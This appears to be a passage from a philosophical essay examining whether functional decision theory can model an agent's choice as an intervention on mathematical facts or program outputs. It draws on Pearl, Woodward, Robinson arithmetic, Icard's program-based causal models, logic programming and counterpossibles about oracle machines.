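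The standard for whether two systems run the same computation should not depend on the outputs that the agent is still deciding between. Bentham's Bulldog describes a puzzle in which someone is psychologically identical to the agent until their prisoner's dilemma, and then defects. If his defection is settled, she should defect. But then they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect after all. The puzzle arises from using their choices in this dilemma to decide whether they are copies. If their programs and their responses to other inputs already establish that they compute the same function, then setting its output to "cooperate" changes his act as well, and the reasoning does not become circular.

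There may also be no sharp line between copies and non-copies. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that programs cannot be sorted into classes so that two programs share a class exactly when they express the same algorithm. One difficulty is that many small edits can turn the agent's program into an entirely different one, even though each edit may seem too slight to produce a new algorithm. If every edit preserved the algorithm, the first and last programs would express the same algorithm.

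This matters for FDT if an arrow must be either present or absent. Suppose an unconnected opponent would cooperate with probability 0.3. Cooperating is worth 2 while the arrow is present, but only 0.6 after the first edit that removes it. MacAskill objects to jumps like this with an example in which a physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor. He finds it implausible that a tiny change in the process should alter how many boxes someone ought to take. Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has such switches, because a tiny change in value can make a different option best. He adds that CDT can switch when the agent's uncertainty about the causal structure changes slightly.

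Demski's reply is convincing if the agent divides her probability between the two graphs. As the edits accumulate, her probability r that the opponent's output would change with hers can fall gradually from 1 to 0. The values of her options also change gradually, and only her choice switches abruptly, when r passes one half. She still has to decide how much each edit should lower r. She can't do this by counting edits, because renaming a thousand variables doesn't change a program's output, while changing a single character can turn "cooperate" into "defect."

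## Why cutting arrows breaks down for mathematical facts

Suppose an agent knows exactly which machines compute her decision function. She can draw an arrow from the function's output to each of them. Under FDT, she then sets the output and recomputes everything downstream. Pearl devised this operation for variables such as whether a sprinkler is on, and it relies on several features of those variables that sums and program outputs lack.

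### What an intervention takes for granted

Some philosophers explain causation in terms of manipulation: roughly, X causes Y if changing X is a way of changing Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives reasons for basing such theories on interventions instead of free human actions, and discusses versions by Pearl and by James Woodward. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward set out conditions on whatever does the setting. A passer-by who wants to know whether the sprinkler affects the pavement has to meet all of them:

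- Her action determines whether the sprinkler runs.
- While she controls the sprinkler, it does not respond to the season or to anything else that normally affects it.
- She affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so she must not spill a bucket of water on the way.
- When she acts has nothing to do with other causes of a wet pavement, so she must not wait until it looks like rain.

Woodward does not require that anyone could carry out the intervention. For example, it makes sense to ask how the tides would change if something moved the Moon further away. But the intervention must at least be coherent.

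Pearl's recipe also requires that we can change one rule without changing the others, a property called *modularity*. If turning the sprinkler on by hand also changed how the pavement responds to rain, the recomputed values would be wrong. In all, the recipe needs a variable that can take more than one value, a rule that belongs to that variable alone, a direction for each arrow, and a way to replace that rule without changing the others.

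The formal definition can be applied without checking whether these conditions hold. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber gives each variable in a causal model a range of values and counts every combination of values as a possible world. In a simpler version of the sprinkler example, the sprinkler runs every day of the dry season and never in the wet season. Only two of the four combinations of season and sprinkler (dry and on, wet and off) obey this rule. Setting the sprinkler to "on" moves the probability of "wet and off" to "wet and on," a world that breaks the rule. Huber gives such worlds some probability from the start, which lets him treat the result of an intervention as an ordinary conditional probability.

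An agent can follow the same procedure on paper for a sum. She gives the variable "6288 + 1048" the range {7336, 3159}, deletes its rule, sets it to 3159 and recomputes what the calculators show. In the sprinkler example, a passer-by can test the prediction by turning on the sprinkler in the wet season and looking at the pavement. But nobody can observe a world where 6288 + 1048 is 3159, so the agent needs some other reason to think that the remaining rules would hold there.

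### Variables that cannot vary

A causal graph fits a set of probabilities if each variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given the values of its parents. Researchers use this condition to rule out graphs, but it rules out none when the variables are mathematical facts that someone already knows.

Suppose she knows the value of every variable in her graph. She then assigns probability 1 to each variable's actual value. Two variables are independent if the probability of every pair of their values is the product of the values' separate probabilities. The actual pair has probability 1, which equals 1 × 1. Any other pair has probability 0, and the product is also 0 because at least one of the values has probability 0. Every variable is therefore independent of every other, so the graph with no arrows fits. All other graphs fit too, because the condition only requires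 independence. Methods for inferring graphs from data usually select the graph with the fewest arrows that fits, so here they would select the one with no arrows.

An agent could not use a graph with no arrows to choose between options. Suppose Fiona knows that her function outputs "take only B," that she will take only B, and that B is full. Setting the output to "take both" in this graph changes neither the prediction nor her act, so the graph gives a payoff of $1,000,000 for each option.

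Physical variables also have only one value each on a given occasion. If Tuesday is dry and the sprinkler is on, those facts are as settled as any. But the sprinkler is off on other days, and the pavement often differs on those days too. Trying other sums does not give similar variation in arithmetic, because it changes the question and leaves the answer to the original one the same. An agent using FDT has to suppose a different answer to the very question she faces.

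### Equivalent statements and the direction of arrows

The equation 7336 − 1048 = 6288 follows in one step from 6288 + 1048 = 7336, and the reverse step is just as short, so it is hard to say which equation depends on the other. Someone can show that a fire doesn't depend on its smoke by clearing the smoke and seeing that the fire still burns, but nobody can remove one of these equations to see whether the other still holds.

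In a more serious example, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a change in Fiona's function to a change in Fermat's last theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They expect that if it were false, elliptic curves, a family of curves with cubic equations, would have different properties. The theorem and the curves are connected, since Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s by establishing a property of elliptic curves that a counterexample would violate. His proof goes from the curves to the theorem, but it doesn't favour an arrow in either direction, because "if the curves have this property, the theorem is true" is equivalent to "if the theorem is false, some curve lacks this property".

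Causal dependence can't be turned around in this way. If the pavement is wet whenever the sprinkler is on, then the sprinkler is off whenever the pavement is dry. But drying the pavement with a mop does not turn the sprinkler off.

Provable equivalence also connects too many facts. Suppose again that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and that Fiona's function outputs "take only B." The ordinary axioms of arithmetic prove both facts, so given those axioms each follows from the other. If this were enough to draw an arrow between them, the digit would depend on her choice. Someone could then persuade her to take both boxes in order to change π, by promising her $2,000,000 if the digit was not a 7. She needs a directed relation that is finer than equivalence, and some proposals take the direction from the order in which a reasoner works out the facts.

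### Supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159

Yudkowsky and Soares compare CDT's way of imagining a different act to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. An FDT agent is supposed to imagine a different sum as well. To do this with Pearl's recipe, the agent has to find the rule that makes the sum 7336, delete it and leave all other rules alone.

The usual axioms contain two rules for addition: adding 0 leaves a number unchanged (the *zero rule*), and raising the second number by 1 raises the total by 1 (the *step rule*). Applying the step rule 1,048 times to 6288 + 0 = 6288 gives 6288 + 1048 = 7336. The same two rules produce every other sum, so neither rule is specific to this one.

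Someone could change 6288 + 1048 to 3159 and keep every other sum the same. Then 6288 + 1047 is still 7335 and 6288 + 1049 is still 7337, so the rule that adding 1 to either number raises the sum by 1 fails on both sides of the changed sum.

She could instead keep the step rule everywhere and work backwards. Then 6288 + 1047 is 3158, and after 1,048 steps she finds that 6288 + 0 is 2111, so adding 0 to 6288 reduces it by 4,177.

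Or she could keep the zero rule and let the step rule fail once, at any of the 1,048 steps. Totals before the failure are normal and totals after it are 4,177 too low.

She could even keep both rules and drop the assumption that the numbers never wrap around. On a clock with 4,177 hours, 7336 and 3159 are the same position because they are one full turn apart. On this clock, 6288 + 1048 is 3159 and the usual laws of addition hold, but the sum is also still 7336, and 4177 equals 0.

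These suppositions disagree about other sums:

| What she keeps | What she gives up | 6288 + 500 | 6288 + 1049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sum | The step rule, just before and just after this sum | 6788 | 7337 |
| The step rule | The zero rule | 2611 | 3160 |
| The zero rule, and the step rule except between 1047 and 1048 | One step | 6788 | 3160 |
| Both rules | The assumption that 4177 differs from 0 | 6788, which is also 2611 | 7337, which is also 3160 |

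In the garden example, the passer-by's action determines where the changes stop. She turned the tap, so the sprinkler no longer responds to the season, but the plumbing and the pavement work as before. Arithmetic has no equivalent action, so an agent has to decide for herself where the changes stop. Philosophers who imagine different mathematical facts to explain physical ones have to do the same.

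Her decision affects what happens to the calculators. A calculator that adds digit by digit starts with 8 + 8 = 16, records 6 and carries 1. If she keeps all the sums of single digits, a working circuit still produces 7336, even though the sum is now supposed to be 3159. For the circuit to produce 3159, she has to suppose that 8 + 8 ends in 9. The circuit will then give an answer ending in 9 whenever it adds two numbers ending in 8, and she may need some of those sums to work out her payoffs.

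### A program that returns 5

Perhaps the agent could avoid contradiction by reasoning from weaker axioms, so that less follows from a false supposition. She would have to weaken them a great deal if the supposition is about the output of a program that halts.

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a theory of the whole numbers that the lecture notes *Robinson's Arithmetic* call "pitifully weak." Besides the zero rule and the step rule, it has similar rules for multiplication, a few basic facts about order, and axioms saying that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. It lacks mathematical induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. It cannot even prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y. But it is strong enough to determine what any halting program returns.

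Take a program that halts and returns 5. A complete record of its run lists every state that it passed through, and we can code the record as a single number, n. Now let "the output is v" mean that some number codes a record of the run ending in v, and that no smaller number codes a record ending in anything else. Q proves that the output is 5 and not 10, as follows:

1. Finding out whether a given number codes a correct record, and what output it ends in, takes only a finite amount of checking. Q can prove the result of any such check.
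2. The number n passes the check with output 5, and no smaller number codes a record with a different output. Q can prove both facts, so it proves that the output is 5.
3. Suppose the output were 10. Then some number m would code a record ending in 10, and no number smaller than m would code a record ending in anything else. Q proves that m is either at most n or greater than n.
4. If m is at most n, it is one of 0, 1, 2, …, n. Q can check each of these, and none codes a record ending in 10.
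5. If m is greater than n, then n is a smaller number that codes a record ending in 5, contrary to what we supposed in step 3. So Q proves that the output is not 10.

The condition about smaller numbers is there because Q is too weak to exclude extra "numbers" that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Without the condition, Q might be unable to rule out that one of these codes a record ending in 10, even though the program has only one output.

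Any theory that contains Q and the claim that the output is 10 is therefore inconsistent. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language (Heck 2022, *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*). If 5 stands for "take only B" and 10 for "take both," the same proof applies to an agent's decision function. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is essentially Q plus induction. Giving up induction would deprive the agent of most of arithmetic, and her theory would still be inconsistent because it would still contain Q.

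Some false claims about programs can be supposed without contradiction. Imagine a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. It therefore stays consistent when we add the false claim that the program halts. The resulting theory is *ω-inconsistent*, as *Robinson's Arithmetic* defines the term: it proves that the program halts after some number of steps, and also proves, for each particular number, that the program does not halt after that many. But a decision function must halt to be useful, and supposing that a halting program returns a different output contradicts Q.

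An agent could give up one of Q's axioms. For example, on a clock with five hours, 5 and 10 are the same position, so a program that returns 5 also returns 10. But if those numbers stand for her two options, the options are also the same. She could instead change her logic. In paraconsistent logics, which Heck mentions, a contradiction does not imply every statement, so she could accept that her function outputs both "take only B" and "take both". But she would still need to know which output to use when working out what is in the box.

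### Whether the supposition leaves her with probabilities

Schwarz raises a related problem about proof by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. The result must have a prime factor that was not among them, which is a contradiction. In such arguments, mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd. Schwarz says that if FDT's suppositions work this way, the theory is doomed, because anything would follow from them, as it does on the orthodox view of counterpossibles.

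When an FDT agent supposes that her decision function has an output it does not in fact have, she must accept some consequences of that supposition and not others. Schwarz doubts that her probabilities would still be coherent. Presumably she remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she might be unsure whether 0 = 1. But elementary arithmetic implies that her function does not have the supposed output. She would then give probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something that follows from them, which the laws of probability do not allow.

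This also threatens a result that FDT's defenders rely on. James Joyce proved in 1999 that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that his theorem covers FDT. Schwarz objects that the theorem assumes that suppositions preserve coherence and that an act takes place on the supposition used to evaluate it. FDT violates the second assumption if a blackmailer threatens only people who she predicts will pay. On the supposition that the agent's function outputs "refuse," the agent probably receives no threat and so does not refuse one.

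Kocurek answers the objection about coherence by distinguishing what words like "not" and "and" mean in an agent's own thinking from what they mean when a theorist describes her. He compares the agent to an intuitionist, a logician who does not accept "A or not A" for every sentence A. An intuitionist may give "A or not A" a probability below 1, in his own sense of "not." The theorist can still give a probability of 1 to the claim that, in each scenario the intuitionist considers, A either is true or fails to be true. The laws of probability apply to the theorist's "not." Similarly, an agent may suppose that both A and its negation hold, in her sense of "not," and the theorist can describe her supposition with ordinary probabilities.

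Suppose Fiona's function actually outputs "take only B," and she imagines that it outputs "take both." She considers two scenarios in which the axioms of arithmetic are true and the output is "take both." Box B is empty in the first, which she gives a probability of 0.99, and full in the second, which she gives 0.01. Each scenario implies a contradiction, but the theorist treats it as a list of the sentences that hold there. The two probabilities sum to 1, and taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000, as before.

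This answers the charge of incoherence well, but not the objection about blackmail. It also leaves open which probabilities Fiona should use. If she swapped the two figures, so that box B was full with probability 0.99, her probabilities would be just as coherent. Taking both would then be worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than taking only B, so she would take both.

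Kocurek suggests treating the supposition of something impossible as a change in what one's words mean. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent looks for interpretations under which its "if" part is true and checks whether the "then" part is true under them. The sentence "6288 + 1048 = 3159" is true if "+" stands for addition modulo 4,177. It is also true if "3159" is a name for the number 7336, in which case only the way people read the calculators needs to change. Kocurek acknowledges that vastly many interpretations are possible and that context determines which are reasonable. For an agent choosing between boxes, selecting the reasonable interpretations is as hard as selecting the right graph.

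### Whether ignorance restores the variation

A defender of logical graphs can reply that agents do not know all of mathematics. For the observer who had not yet multiplied 123 by 456, the product was not a constant, and the graph with no arrows did not fit her probabilities. The same is true of an agent's own output while she is still deliberating.

This restores the variation, but the graph now depends on what she doesn't know. The blog post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* accepts this consequence. It describes two players who each get 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. In one version, someone tells the agent that the other player will make the same choice as she does. In another, she learns only that the other player chooses A. When she imagines choosing B, she imagines the other player also choosing B in the first version but still choosing A in the second. The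 players could be exactly the same in both versions, and the post concludes that logical counterfactuals are more about the agent's knowledge than about the physical world.

The disguised copy from the prisoner's dilemma shows why this is a problem. Suppose the agent bases her arrows on her own probabilities. At first she does not recognise the copy and treats its output as independent of hers, so she draws no arrow and defects. When she finds a proof that it computes her function, the two outputs become perfectly correlated for her, so she draws arrows to both acts and cooperates. Once she works out what the function returns, both outputs are constants for her, so the correlation disappears and she has no basis for the arrows. The programs did not change, and by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition both acts depended on the same function throughout.

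An agent's choice depends on her beliefs under every decision theory, so that dependence is not an objection. But beliefs about an ordinary causal graph are about something outside her. If two people disagree about whether the sprinkler wets the pavement, at least one of them is wrong, and the one who sees that the pavement is wet can keep the arrow. If arrows between mathematical facts come from ignorance, two people with different gaps in their knowledge can draw different graphs and both be right.

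The agent might keep using a graph from a time when she knew less. The blog post *Operationalizing FDT* notes that one can infer causal structure from probabilities only if one does not already know the values of the variables. It therefore calls for a way to "forget" logical facts, or to return to a state before one knew them, but proposes no specific method. An agent facing the disguised copy would have to go back far enough to forget what her function returns, but not so far that she forgets the proof that the copy computes it.

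An agent who deliberates is working out what her function outputs, so if her graph depends on not knowing the answer, she has to draw it before she finishes. Even then, her ignorance gives her only correlations. It does not determine which way the arrows point, or give the product of 123 and 456 a rule of its own that someone could replace. It only keeps her from noticing the consequences of a false supposition. She can suppose that the product is 56,098 until she notices that 123 and 456 are both multiples of 3, so their product must be a multiple of 9, and 56,098 is not.

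## Setting a value inside a running program

A programmer can replace one line of a program, leave the other lines as they were and run the result. Arithmetic can't be edited this way, because nobody can delete the rule that makes 6288 + 1048 equal 7336 and leave every other sum alone. If an agent's decision function and the predictor are both pieces of code, she might hope to set her function's output by changing one line and leaving the rest as it was.

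### Three edits to Newcomb's problem

Here is a short program for Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is always right:

```
define choose():  return "both"

prediction := choose()
if prediction = "only B" then B := 1000000 else B := 0
act := choose()
if act = "only B" then payoff := B else payoff := B + 1000
```

The function `choose` is the agent's decision function. Its body is a single instruction here, but it could be a long deliberation that ends in the same answer. The predictor is perfect because it calls the same function as the agent. As written, the program predicts "both," leaves box B empty and pays $1,000.

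To find out what taking only B would be worth, someone could overwrite the act where the program uses it, replacing `act := choose()` with `act := "only B"`. The prediction still comes from `choose`, so B is empty and the payoff is $0. Writing "both" there gives $1,000, so taking both boxes pays more. Carl, who follows CDT, reasons this way.

She could instead edit the definition of `choose`. The prediction then changes along with the act, so the payoff is $1,000,000 if `choose` returns "only B" and $1,000 if it returns "both." Taking only B, which FDT recommends, now pays more.

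Suppose next that the predictor's programmer prefers not to share code and writes a separate function:

```
define simulate():  if 1 + 1 = 2 then return "both" else return "only B"

prediction := simulate()
```

The rest of the program is unchanged. Editing `choose` to return "only B" no longer affects the prediction, so B stays empty and taking both boxes is again the better choice.

| What someone edits | Payoff with "only B" | Payoff with "both" |
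|---|---|---|
| The line that sets the act | $0 | $1,000 |
| `choose`, when the predictor also calls `choose` | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| `choose`, when the predictor calls `simulate` | $0 | $1,000 |

The program with one shared function and the program with two separate functions behave identically until someone edits them. Since `choose` and `simulate` compute the same function, the act and the prediction both depend on that function by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, and FDT should recommend taking only B in either program. But an edit directly changes only one piece of code, so its effects depend on the text of the program, while FDT's advice is supposed to depend on what the program computes. One could edit every piece of code that computes the agent's function, but there is no general method for finding them all, as the disguised copy showed.

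Even editing the shared function does not change a mathematical fact. The edited program contains a different function, as if a technician had loaded another program before the copies were made.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) points out that a causal model's predictions apply to the real world only once someone has determined which actions count as which interventions. Overwriting the act changes one agent's output at the last moment, while editing the shared function changes every program that calls it, before the game begins. CDT and FDT disagree about which intervention better models making a choice, and examining the program cannot resolve this disagreement.

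### What a compiler can rearrange

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and usually rewrites it to make it faster. It has to preserve the program's output, but not what the program would output after an edit. Several ordinary optimisations therefore change the answers in the table.

A compiler may *inline* a function, which means copying its body into each place that calls it. The shared `choose` then becomes two separate pieces of code, and if only the agent's piece is edited, taking both boxes wins. Compilation can also join separate functions. A compiler can evaluate 1 + 1 in advance and shorten `simulate` to `return "both"`, which makes it identical to `choose`. Some build tools merge identical functions to save space, and an edit to the merged function changes both the act and the prediction.

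A compiler might also avoid calling `choose` a second time by replacing the second call with `act := prediction`. Overwriting the prediction would then change the act too, as though the predictor controlled the agent. Since nothing in this program depends on outside input, the compiler could even compute the result in advance and reduce the program to `payoff := 1000`. This program gives the same payoff as the original, but it has no act, prediction or decision function to set.

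Using the text that the programmer wrote is a reasonable rule for software, but it cannot be applied to a human agent who meets a predictor, because nobody wrote the source code of their world. A program that only updated the positions of particles would contain no call to `choose`, just as Soares and Fallenstein's physical model had no variable for the agent's algorithm. Someone could rewrite the program so that calls to a single function replaced both the particles that do the agent's reasoning and those that do the predictor's. The rewritten program would behave exactly as before, so its behaviour could not show that this was the right way to divide it up.

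### Holding a variable fixed

The philosopher Thomas Icard gave a general definition of an intervention on a program in *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017). An intervention takes the text of a program and produces a new program. The new program first sets the chosen variables to their new values. It then runs the old instructions but ignores any that would change those variables, so the variables keep their new values to the end.

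In this framework one sets variables and not functions. To represent the edit to the shared function, a programmer has to give its output a variable of its own:

```
output := choose()
prediction := output
if prediction = "only B" then B := 1000000 else B := 0
act := output
if act = "only B" then payoff := B else payoff := B + 1000
```

Holding `output` at "only B" gives $1,000,000, and holding `act` at "only B" gives $0.

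Icard also defines a program's causal graph, which has an arrow from X to Y if changing X alone can change Y while every other variable is held fixed at some values. In the program above, `output` has arrows to `prediction` and `act`, as in Fiona's logical graph. The original program has no arrow between `prediction` and `act` and no variable with arrows to both, although their values always match. The version in which a compiler wrote `act := prediction` has an arrow from `prediction` to `act`.

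These arrows need not represent causes. Icard notes that a program can treat "If the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" the same way as "If the vase had dropped, it would have broken." This is attractive for FDT, which needs logical and physical dependence in one graph. But the programmer has to write the line that makes blue depend on turquoise.

Someone who has the source code still cannot always work out the graph. Icard proves this with a program that runs a second program on the value of X and writes the result to Y. There is an arrow from X to Y exactly when the second program gives different results for different values of X, and no procedure can decide this for every program. A long enough search through the possible settings will find an arrow if there is one, but the search may never end if there is none.

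### Principles that fail for programs

Pearl recomputes a causal graph by solving its equations, whereas Icard runs a program step by step. The two methods can disagree. In Icard's example, Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would both like to help him if he were in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other is already on the way. The program has four steps:

1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam is not on the way, Bea decides to help.
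2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea is not on the way, Cam decides to help.
3. If Bea has decided to help, she sets off.
4. If Cam has decided to help, Cam sets off.

At the start nobody is on the way. If we hold "Alf is in trouble" at true, both neighbours decide to help before either has set off, so both go. If we also hold "Bea is on the way" at true from the start, Cam sees her going at step 2 and stays home. So if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go.

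This cannot happen with Pearl's equations. If setting A makes B and C true, also replacing the rule for B with "B is true" leaves that solution in place, so C is still true. Logicians call this principle *composition* or *cautious monotonicity*. It also holds on accounts like Lewis's that rank possible worlds by closeness. An agent relies on it when she supposes that her function outputs "cooperate," works out that her copy cooperates, and adds the copy's cooperation to her supposition before calculating the rest. In a program, adding the copy's cooperation in this way can change the answer.

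Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, acknowledge that the example no longer works if the programmer uses a separate variable for each moment, since "Bea is on the way at the start" and "Bea is on the way later" are then different suppositions. But they think requiring this in every case is too strict. The requirement would also be awkward for FDT, because a function's output does not occur at any moment. In *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018), Ibeling extended the logic to programs that use chance, and composition fails there too.

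Ibeling and Icard worked out exactly which few principles hold for all programs. They include that if A were true, A would be true, and that whatever follows logically from the consequences of a supposition is also a consequence of it. An agent comparing her options also needs each option to have exactly one payoff. A deterministic program cannot halt with two different payoffs for the same option, and if it also halts under every intervention, each option has exactly one.

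A program that does not halt causes the same trouble as the orthodox view of counterpossibles. On Ibeling and Icard's definition, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true whenever the altered program halts. Suppose the casino running Newcomb's problem adds a check before it pays:

```
while act ≠ prediction:  wait
```

The check makes no difference to an ordinary run, because the act and the prediction match. But if we hold the act at "only B" while the prediction is "both," the program waits forever. It is then true both that the agent would get nothing and that she would get $1,000,000. Here the supposition is possible, so she could reasonably count an endless wait as a payoff of zero. But Ibeling and Icard prove that no general procedure can determine whether an altered program will halt with a given result, so she will not always know when to count the payoff as zero.

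A program can also detect an intervention by trying to change a variable and checking whether its value changed. If it did not, someone is holding the variable fixed. Ibeling and Icard use this test to show that any finite list of conditionals consistent with their principles is true of some program. The program checks which variables someone is holding fixed and then produces the result specified in the list. A version of the Newcomb program could behave normally in ordinary runs but pay $5 whenever someone held the act fixed. Holding the act fixed would then affect the payoff other than through the act, which Woodward's conditions for an intervention rule out. The agent therefore cannot learn what an edited program would do just by watching the unedited one run.

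### Interventions in programs that use chance

Probabilistic programming languages let programs make random choices and let users condition on observations. Pearl's method for counterfactuals about a particular occasion also works in these languages. The user updates the model on the observations, intervenes on it, and then runs the altered model forward.

Icard illustrates this with a race. A tortoise starts at position 1 and moves one place at each step. A hare starts at 0 and at each step has a one-in-four chance of jumping one to seven places, with each distance equally likely. Suppose the hare jumped one place, stayed put, and then jumped three places, catching the tortoise at position 4. Now suppose instead that it had not moved at the first step. The program keeps the later random choices as they were, so the hare still stays put and then jumps three places. It is then at 3 while the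 tortoise is at 4, so it has not caught up. At the next step the tortoise moves to 5, and the hare needs a new jump of at least two places to catch up, which has a probability of 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

A programmer could treat an unfinished calculation in the same way. Instead of multiplying 123 by 456, the program could pick 56,088 or 56,098 at random and send that number to both calculators. Users could then condition on the product or intervene on it, as they could with a coin toss. But this works only because the program no longer does the multiplication and the programmer has already decided which parts of the program will use the random number.

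*Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (2019) represents a causal model as a program and an intervention as another program that edits the model's source code. It uses Bayesian inference to estimate from data which causal structures are probable. Applying this method to a logical graph would require data from cases in which someone had set a function's output, and there are no such cases.

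### Interventions on rules

A logic program is a list of rules of the form "this is true if these other things are true." *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) defines an intervention on a statement as deleting every rule that could make it true, then adding the statement as a fact if it is being set to true. For example, a program might contain the rule "someone carries matches if she smokes." To set "she carries matches" to true, one deletes this rule and adds the statement as a fact, which does not change whether she smokes.

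The rules also provide the graph, which has an arrow to each statement from every condition in the rules for that statement. A rule in a logic program has a direction, unlike the equivalence between the statements about Fermat's last theorem and elliptic curves, but the programmer chooses that direction. If the programmer had written "someone smokes if she carries matches," then giving someone matches would make her a smoker in the program.

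Rückschloß and Weitkämper found that interventions can go wrong when rules form a loop. In their example, Anna and Kilian are at home when two children, Martina and Lukas, ring the bell on Halloween. Anna hears it with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4. Each answers the door if they hear the bell and the other does not answer. If Anna answers, the children get one bar of chocolate, and each child eats it if the other does not. If Kilian answers, the children get nothing.

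The probability that both adults hear the bell is 1/2. When they both hear it, the rules allow three outcomes: Kilian answers, Anna answers and Lukas eats the chocolate, or Anna answers and Martina eats it. A standard way of interpreting such programs gives each outcome the same probability, so Anna answers in two thirds of these cases. She also answers when only she hears the bell, which has probability 1/6. In total, she answers with probability 1/6 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2.

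Now suppose Martina feels ill and decides not to eat any chocolate. When both adults hear the bell, only two outcomes remain, and Anna answers in half of these cases. The total probability that Anna answers falls to 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12. Martina's decision has changed the probability that Anna answered the door, although the door comes before the chocolate in the graph.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper solve this by treating each loop as a unit and calculating the units in causal order. Who answers the door is then settled before who eats the chocolate, and Anna's probability is 5/12 whether or not Martina is ill. The problem does not arise in *stratified* programs, which have no loops through "not," because each combination of outside facts then allows only one outcome. Loops through "not" would arise in decision theory if two agents each tried to predict the other and do the opposite.

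When a computer learns the rules from data, it may not learn their direction. Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, give conditions under which the probabilities determine every arrow. For example, if two things are independent causes of a third, the correlations among the three can show that the arrows point towards the third. It helps to assume that arrows between the same two kinds of thing always point the same way, so that if fire causes smoke in a house, it also causes smoke in a cigarette. But Wurm and colleagues require every learned rule to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because rules that hold with certainty create misleading independences. Suppose A determines B, and B affects C. Anyone who knows A also knows B, so learning B gives them no more information about C, even though B affects C directly.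 The rules that matter most to FDT hold with certainty, because a program's text and input determine its output.

*Causal Explanations for Stratified Datalog* (Thapa and Staab, 2026) avoids changing rules altogether by allowing interventions only on a program's input facts. In its example, applicants are approved if they are eligible and nothing blocks them, and being high-risk blocks anyone who has not had a review. A high-risk applicant who is neither eligible nor reviewed would be approved only if both facts were changed. Every such supposition is possible, because the program would give that answer for those inputs. An agent could use the same method to work out what she would do if she had seen something else, but FDT requires her to suppose a different output for what she has actually seen.

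### Answers from an oracle

Computability theorists also reason about computations that no program can carry out. An *oracle machine* is an ordinary program with access to an imaginary store, the oracle, that holds the correct answer to every question of some kind. The philosopher Matthias Jenny argues that work on such machines depends on counterpossibles (conditionals whose "if" part is impossible), and that some counterpossibles about these machines are false.

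Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, considers three problems that no algorithm can solve. The validity problem is to decide which sentences of a standard formal logic are true whatever their terms refer to. The halting problem is to decide which programs stop. The third problem is to decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. Jenny compares two claims:

- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also solve the halting problem.
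- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also decide arithmetical truth.

The first claim appears true, because for any program one can write a sentence that is valid exactly when the program halts. The second appears false, because even a machine with an oracle for validity cannot decide arithmetical truth. On the orthodox view both are true, because no algorithm could have solved the validity problem.

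Jenny says that textbooks use such conditionals to explain *reducibility*, the field's central notion. Martin Davis, for example, introduces it by asking, "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" If all the answers were true, every unsolvable problem would be reducible to every other, and the field would have nothing to study. Jenny thinks that philosophers should give up the orthodox view rather than tell mathematicians this.

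The impossible supposition could be replaced with a possible one, such as being handed an oracle. Jenny accepts that a definition in terms of oracles picks out the right cases, but replies that Hartley Rogers, in his standard textbook, first explains reducibility with a conditional and then uses that understanding to judge which formal definition is best. Another replacement, supposing that the laws of nature allowed a machine that solved the problem, gives wrong answers. A machine that took one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, and so on would complete infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could solve both problems in some pairs of unsolvable problems where neither is reducible to the other. For such a pair, it is still true that "if the laws of nature allowed a machine that solved one, they would allow a machine that solved the other."

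Dohrn replies in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles* that theorists need only the intuition that some of these conditionals are true and others false. Theorists accept a conditional when an argument leads from its "if" part to its "then" part without relying on whether the "if" part is possible. Such an argument leads from validity to halting, but not from validity to arithmetical truth. These intuitions can guide the choice of a definition even if all the conditionals are true.

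Dohrn's account plausibly describes what the theorists do, but an agent could not use it to choose. Suppose she imagines that `choose` returns "only B" when the predictor calls `simulate`. She can argue that `simulate` always matches `choose`, so box B is full. She can also work through `simulate` line by line, find that it returns "both," and conclude that box B is empty. Neither argument depends on whether what she imagines is possible.

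Jenny's suppositions are also milder than hers. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, from a mailing-list exchange with Jenny, Burgess (2016) came to understand these suppositions as denying the Church–Turing thesis rather than a mathematical truth. The thesis holds that Turing machines, a standard kind of abstract computer, can carry out every algorithm. Someone can suppose that the validity problem is solved by a method no Turing machine can carry out, and still accept the theorem that no Turing machine solves it.

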